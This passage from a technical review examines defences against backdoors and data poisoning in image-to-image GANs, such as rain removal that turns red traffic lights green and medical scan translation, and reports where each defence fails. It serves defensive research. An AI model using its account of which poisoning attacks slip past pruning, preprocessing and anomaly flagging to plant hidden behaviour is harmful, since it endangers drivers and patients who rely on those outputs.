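It failed when the attacker had added neurons to a clean model. A static inspection found this attack because blocks of zeros separated the added weights from the original ones. But when Rawat and colleagues used a similar method to hide a picture of a stop sign in StyleGAN, a large model that generates human faces, the weights looked normal. The attack made the model about 18% bigger, which they thought would not immediately raise suspicion. They concluded that searching for the picture seemed to be the only way to detect the attack.

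They did not score the dynamic inspections separately. They also warn that a tester needs access to the model's weights and code, because a supplier who offers the model only as an online service could add a simple branch that returns the hidden picture when given the trigger. No amount of random sampling would expose that branch.

### What carries over to paired models

A company could use the same static inspection on a pix2pix model. It might catch a supplier who had added a second path or extra neurons, but it would reveal little after ordinary data poisoning, because the victim trains a standard network in the standard way and the false change is stored in the same kind of weights as everything else.

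Random sampling needs more adaptation. The main input to a rain-removal model is a photograph, and a tester would learn little from random pixels about how the model treats traffic lights, so the tester has to supply realistic street scenes.

A tester could search for a backdoor that returns one fixed picture, such as the bug in the attack by Jiang and colleagues, by looking for a small change to an ordinary photograph that makes the output unrecognisable. A clean model might also respond badly to some small changes, so the tester would need to know how large a change is normally needed to make the output unrecognisable.

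Searching for a false green light would be much less useful, because a clean rain-removal model also produces green lights when the input contains them. The tester would have to search for a mismatch between input and output, such as a light that changes colour. A model poisoned without a trigger turns any ordinary red light green, so testing it on a photograph of a red light would be simpler than searching.

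Rawat and colleagues also tried ordinary data poisoning on their GANs, adding the hidden picture to the training set. The picture had to make up at least 10% of the set before the GAN reproduced it reasonably well, and at that level training was unstable. In theory, a GAN trained this way would also produce the picture in about 10% of its outputs, where anyone would notice it. A paired model doesn't have this problem because the source image determines when the false change appears, so the low poisoning rate in the traffic-light attack is not surprising.

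### Finding a malicious participant

When hospitals train a model through federated learning, the server can't inspect their images, but it can compare how training goes at each hospital. Jin and Li tested this with four simulated participants, each with 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. One of them had pasted the same small square of coloured noise onto all its images.

Each participant sent the server its generator's weights and training loss. The attacker's discriminator quickly learned to recognise real images by the square, so its loss fell almost to zero and the generator's loss rose. From about the eleventh round, the server used an isolation forest to flag any participant whose generator loss was unusual. This algorithm splits the values at random and flags those that end up alone after only a few splits.

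The server did not expel a flagged participant but reduced its weight in the shared model. The *c*th time it flagged someone, it multiplied that participant's weight by 0.9 to the power *c*. After five flags, the weight had shrunk to

$$0.9^{1+2+3+4+5}=0.9^{15}\approx 0.21$$

of its original value, and after ten it would be about 0.003. If the server never flagged the other three participants, the attacker's share of the shared model would fall from 25% to about 6% and then to 0.1%.

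Jin and Li also tried a different training loss that makes it harder for the discriminator to dominate. The table gives FID scores (lower is better) for the resulting images.

| Condition | FID |
|---|---|
| No attack | 122 |
| Attack, no defence | 394 |
| Attack, server flags unusual losses | 132 |
| Attack, different training loss | 110 |
| Attack, both defences | 103 |

Flagging restored most of the lost quality. The two lowest scores are better than the score without an attack, probably because the new loss improves training in general. The comparison didn't include an unattacked GAN with that loss, so the scores don't show how much harm the attack still did. The outline of the square remained visible in some images with the new loss alone, but disappeared with both defences.

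The method detected an attack that ruins the images, but a hospital that altered 6% of its pairs to teach a small, plausible change would probably have a normal loss, because the generator can learn to match the altered targets and the change covers few pixels. An honest hospital with an unusual scanner might have a more abnormal loss. With four participants, the server acts only when it flags exactly one, so if it wrongly flagged an honest hospital, it would penalise that hospital and not the attacker.

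A later version, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, extends the method to a second medical dataset and to GANs that receive a diagnosis as a label. It also uses larger triggers, covering up to 6.25% of the image. The GANs still don't translate a source image, so the experiments don't cover pairs whose source and target images are falsely matched.

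### Testing on the right images

Someone who wants to know whether a rain-removal model changes red lights can give it rainy photographs and look at the results. The difficulty is that an ordinary test set may contain few red lights or none. If a share *q* of street photographs shows one, the chance that a random sample of *n* photographs includes at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose one photograph in 200 shows a red light, so *q* is 0.005. A test set of 100 photographs has only a 39% chance of including one. To make the chance at least 95%, the tester needs

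$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.005)}\approx 598$$

photographs. If the model changes only half of the red lights it meets, the tester needs about 1,197 to have the same chance of including a changed one. And if the change requires a trigger that appears beside a red light in one photograph in 100,000, the number rises to about 300,000. In each case the tester also has to notice the changed light, which an average PSNR would not reveal.

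Testers can save a lot of effort by deliberately collecting images of red lights. If the model changed 5% of red lights, the chance that it would leave all 60 in an independent sample unchanged is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A tester who saw no change in 60 could therefore be fairly confident that the model changes fewer than one red light in 20, at least in similar scenes without a trigger.

Ding and colleagues did something like this to measure their attack, using separate datasets of traffic lights and signs. A buyer would have to think of the right objects to test without knowing which ones the attacker chose. For a car, these might include lights, signs, pedestrians and lane markings. For a medical model, they would include each kind of lesion a doctor needs to see, and the tester should score lesions separately from the healthy tissue around them.

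### Removing the behaviour

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning for classifiers in 2018. It doesn't require anyone to know what the backdoor does, but it does require some trusted clean data. It has three main steps:

1. Run the clean data through the model and record how active each neuron is, usually in one of the later layers.
2. Switch off the least active neurons first, and stop before the model's normal performance falls too far.
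3. Train the pruned model further on the clean data to repair the damage.

The method relies on the backdoor using neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. In a classifier, a neuron that responds to the trigger may do almost nothing on clean images, so removing it has little effect on how those images are classified.

Ding and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their poisoned rain-removal model. They could not remove the false change without also damaging rain removal, and both PSNR and SSIM fell as they pruned more neurons. In their examples, the pruned model turned red lights black instead of green. They also found that fine-pruning needed much more computation for this model than for a classifier.

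A black light is less misleading than a green one because it doesn't signal that the car may go, but it still hides the instruction to stop. The defence prevented the attacker from getting a green light, but it didn't make the output faithful.

One possible explanation is that the poisoned model uses some neurons to erase the red light and others to draw the green one, and pruning might remove enough neurons to disrupt the drawing but not the erasing. This is speculation, because Ding and colleagues did not examine individual neurons. They also don't say whether the pruned model had a trigger, which affects what pruning could be expected to do. Without a trigger, the relevant neurons are active whenever a red light appears, so clean data with many red lights would protect them from pruning.

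However, the same clean data could help in the third step. Pairs in which a red light stays red contradict the poisoned pairs, and enough of them should teach the model the right colour. If the clean data contains no red lights, further training gives the model no examples of the right colour to learn from.

Rawat and colleagues found similar results when they pruned half of the activations in one layer of each of four backdoored GANs that generated handwritten digits. Ordinary digits changed little. When given the trigger, only the model with added neurons produced a digit instead of the devil's face. Two others produced a damaged version of the face, and the one attacked with the method of Salem and colleagues still produced the face almost unchanged.

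They also tried distillation, in which a new model learns to copy the suspect model's outputs for ordinary inputs. The new model never receives the trigger during training, so it isn't trained to produce the hidden picture. In all four cases, its outputs for the trigger were far from the devil's face. However, distillation also changed the ordinary digits somewhat and takes more computation than pruning.

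Distillation might also remove a triggered backdoor from a paired model if the images used to train the new model did not contain the trigger. It would not help against an untriggered attack that turns red lights green, because the new model would learn from the suspect model's outputs, in which every red light had already been changed to green.

Further training without pruning did not remove the backdoor in tests by Jiang and colleagues. They trained their backdoored noise-removal models for up to 50 more passes over clean images, using a tenth as many images as in the original training set. For all five models, the outputs for triggered inputs still matched the picture of the bug with an SSIM of at least 0.997. The clean images contained no trigger, so the extra training never penalised the models for returning the bug.

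### Treating the input

A user who suspects a faint trigger can try to spoil it by reducing the image's colour depth or compressing it as a JPEG before giving it to the model. Reducing an ordinary image from 256 levels per colour channel to 16 merges each group of 16 neighbouring levels into one. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Neither method detects a trigger, so the user doesn't learn whether the model is poisoned.

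Jiang and colleagues tested colour-depth reduction and compression on their own attack. The backdoor remained highly effective as they reduced the colour depth. Compression weakened it, but always harmed the model's ordinary outputs more.

The size of the trigger may explain the result for colour depth, since it could change a pixel by up to 15 levels. With levels merged into groups of 16, a change of 15 moves a pixel into the next group about 94% of the time, so much of the pattern could survive.

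The tests in *BadSR* differ because the researchers treated the source images in the poisoned dataset before training on them, so the model could still learn whatever remained of the trigger. As described earlier, the attack mostly survived, but its success on ESRGAN dropped markedly under compression. The paper does not explain the drop, but it notes that super-resolution users normally avoid heavily compressed images because they want a good picture.

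A test on ESRGAN alone is too little evidence that compression protects paired GANs in general, especially since ESRGAN may have been trained without its discriminator. Stronger evidence would require repeating the test on several paired GANs, each trained with and without its discriminator.

Preprocessing the input, for example by compressing it, does not defend against an attack without a trigger. A model that has learned to turn red lights green will still do so after compression, because the lights in the input are still red. Preprocessing also cannot restore a tumour that the model omits because its training data contained too few tumours.

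Jiang and colleagues also adapted STRIP, a method meant to detect triggered inputs. The user blends the suspect image with many clean ones, runs each blend through the model and compares the outputs. If a trigger survives the blending, the outputs should be unusually alike because they all show the same hidden picture. Without a trigger, they should differ as much as the clean images do.

STRIP was tested on one noise-removal model, using 400 clean images. The outputs varied about as much for a triggered image as for a clean one, which the paper attributes to the blending destroying the faint trigger. STRIP might work better with a conspicuous trigger that survives blending. In the traffic-light attack, though, even a surviving trigger would change only a small part of each output, so the outputs would still differ.

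Some attacks leave the output looking normal and mislead only the software that reads it. Jiang and colleagues tested a defence against one such attack by training the classifiers and object detectors on deliberately disturbed images. The training reduced the attack's success, more for classifiers than for detectors, but did not stop it, and it lowered the accuracy of both on ordinary images by about 3%. It would not help when the output itself shows a false green light, because software that reads the output correctly will still report green.

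### Comparing an output with other evidence

To tell whether a particular output is false, a user needs other evidence about the scene. The checks proposed here follow from how the attacks work, but no experimental results support them.

The simplest test is to look for the same objects in the input and the output. A car could run its traffic-light detector on both the rainy photograph and the cleaned one, match the lights by position and raise an alarm if a light is red in one and green in the other. This would work whether or not the attack uses a trigger, and it would also catch accidental errors.

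People use rain removal because detectors make mistakes on rainy images, so a detector's readings before and after rain removal will sometimes disagree even when the model hasn't been poisoned. Suppose a detector misreads 4% of lights in the rainy photographs and 1% in the cleaned ones. If those errors rarely coincide, the two readings will disagree for about 5% of lights, or about 50 false alarms in 1,000 lights.

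A model that turned every red light green would cause disagreements at nearly every red light and none at green lights, a pattern that would soon be noticeable in the records. The check could therefore be better at detecting a poisoned model over many journeys than at deciding whether a single output is false, though, as a precaution, a car could treat any disputed light as red.

For super-resolution, the user can shrink the output to the input's size and subtract the input, which is the same check that can be run on training pairs. This needs no detector and would reveal both a changed light and a picture of a bug.

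Medical translation is harder to check because the input and output images are supposed to look different. A hospital would need one detector for tumours in FLAIR scans and another for T1 scans, and each would make its own errors. If the input contains no trace of a feature in the output, as may happen when a model predicts PET from MRI, comparing the two images cannot show whether the feature is real.

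A user could also run two models on the same input and compare their outputs. If the models were trained on independent data, an attacker who poisoned one dataset would affect only one of them, and a trigger planted in that model would normally have no effect on the other. The user wouldn't have to list the objects that matter, because any large difference would stand out. Paired GANs are fast, so running a second one would add little delay.

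If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third model could break the tie but would take more work. Even two clean models will differ in many small ways, so the user has to decide how large a difference matters. A traffic light may cover fewer pixels than these ordinary differences.

Independence may be the hardest condition to meet. Two staining models from different companies could both have trained on the BCI collection and learned the same false change. Models can also share a fault without sharing any training images. If two hospitals each trained a model mostly on healthy volunteers, both models might leave out the same tumour, and their agreement would give doctors false confidence.

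### Detecting synthesis is not detecting falsehood

Software can find small areas that a GAN has drawn inside a real scan. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework*, built a detector for the lung-scan attack by Mirsky and colleagues. They used the published attack software to add or remove nodules in 3,540 cases.

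Each slice of a scan measures 512 by 512 pixels, and the altered part can be less than 1% of it. The detector therefore moves a window of 32 by 32 pixels across the slice and estimates the chance that each part is fake. It combines these estimates into a map, and a second program uses the texture of the map to classify the slice as altered or unaltered.

The network classified 93.5% of the test slices correctly when it examined them in small patches, but its accuracy fell to 66% when the researchers gave it whole slices. This is further evidence that examining an image in small patches can reveal what an overall judgement misses. These figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers divided the slices at random, so neighbouring slices from the same altered nodule could be in both the training set and the test set.

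A smaller test on eight separate scans avoids that problem. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 658 slices in two unaltered scans. In the six altered scans, it missed many individual slices but found all 11 altered places listed in the results. The description of the scans, however, implies there were 12.

When Zhang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two kinds of forgery, the software was better at finding removed nodules (97%) than added ones (90%). The warned radiologists, by contrast, found removed nodules harder to detect. The software responds to traces that a GAN leaves in the pixels regardless of what it draws.

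The detector can't simply be used on translated images, because it classes harmless GAN processing as forgery. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to 5,000 lung slices, removed it with a CycleGAN and trained their detector to distinguish the results from the original slices. It was right 99.8% of the time, even though nobody had added or removed a nodule in those images.

In the lung-scan attack, GAN traces are suspicious because the rest of the scan came from a scanner. A translated image has these traces throughout, so the detector's map would mark the whole image as suspicious even if the model had not been poisoned.

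Such a detector could still help a hospital that keeps only real scans and wants to check whether someone has slipped in a synthetic one. Even then, the detector would have to have been trained on the right kind of generator, because Zhang and colleagues found that it worked less well on GANs not in its training set.

A detector that distinguishes false outputs from faithful ones would have to be trained on both kinds from the same translation model, so that it could not rely on traces of synthesis. It would probably also need the source image, since a false green light can look exactly like a real one. The developer would have to supply examples of the false change, and a detector trained on altered traffic lights might miss an altered speed-limit sign.
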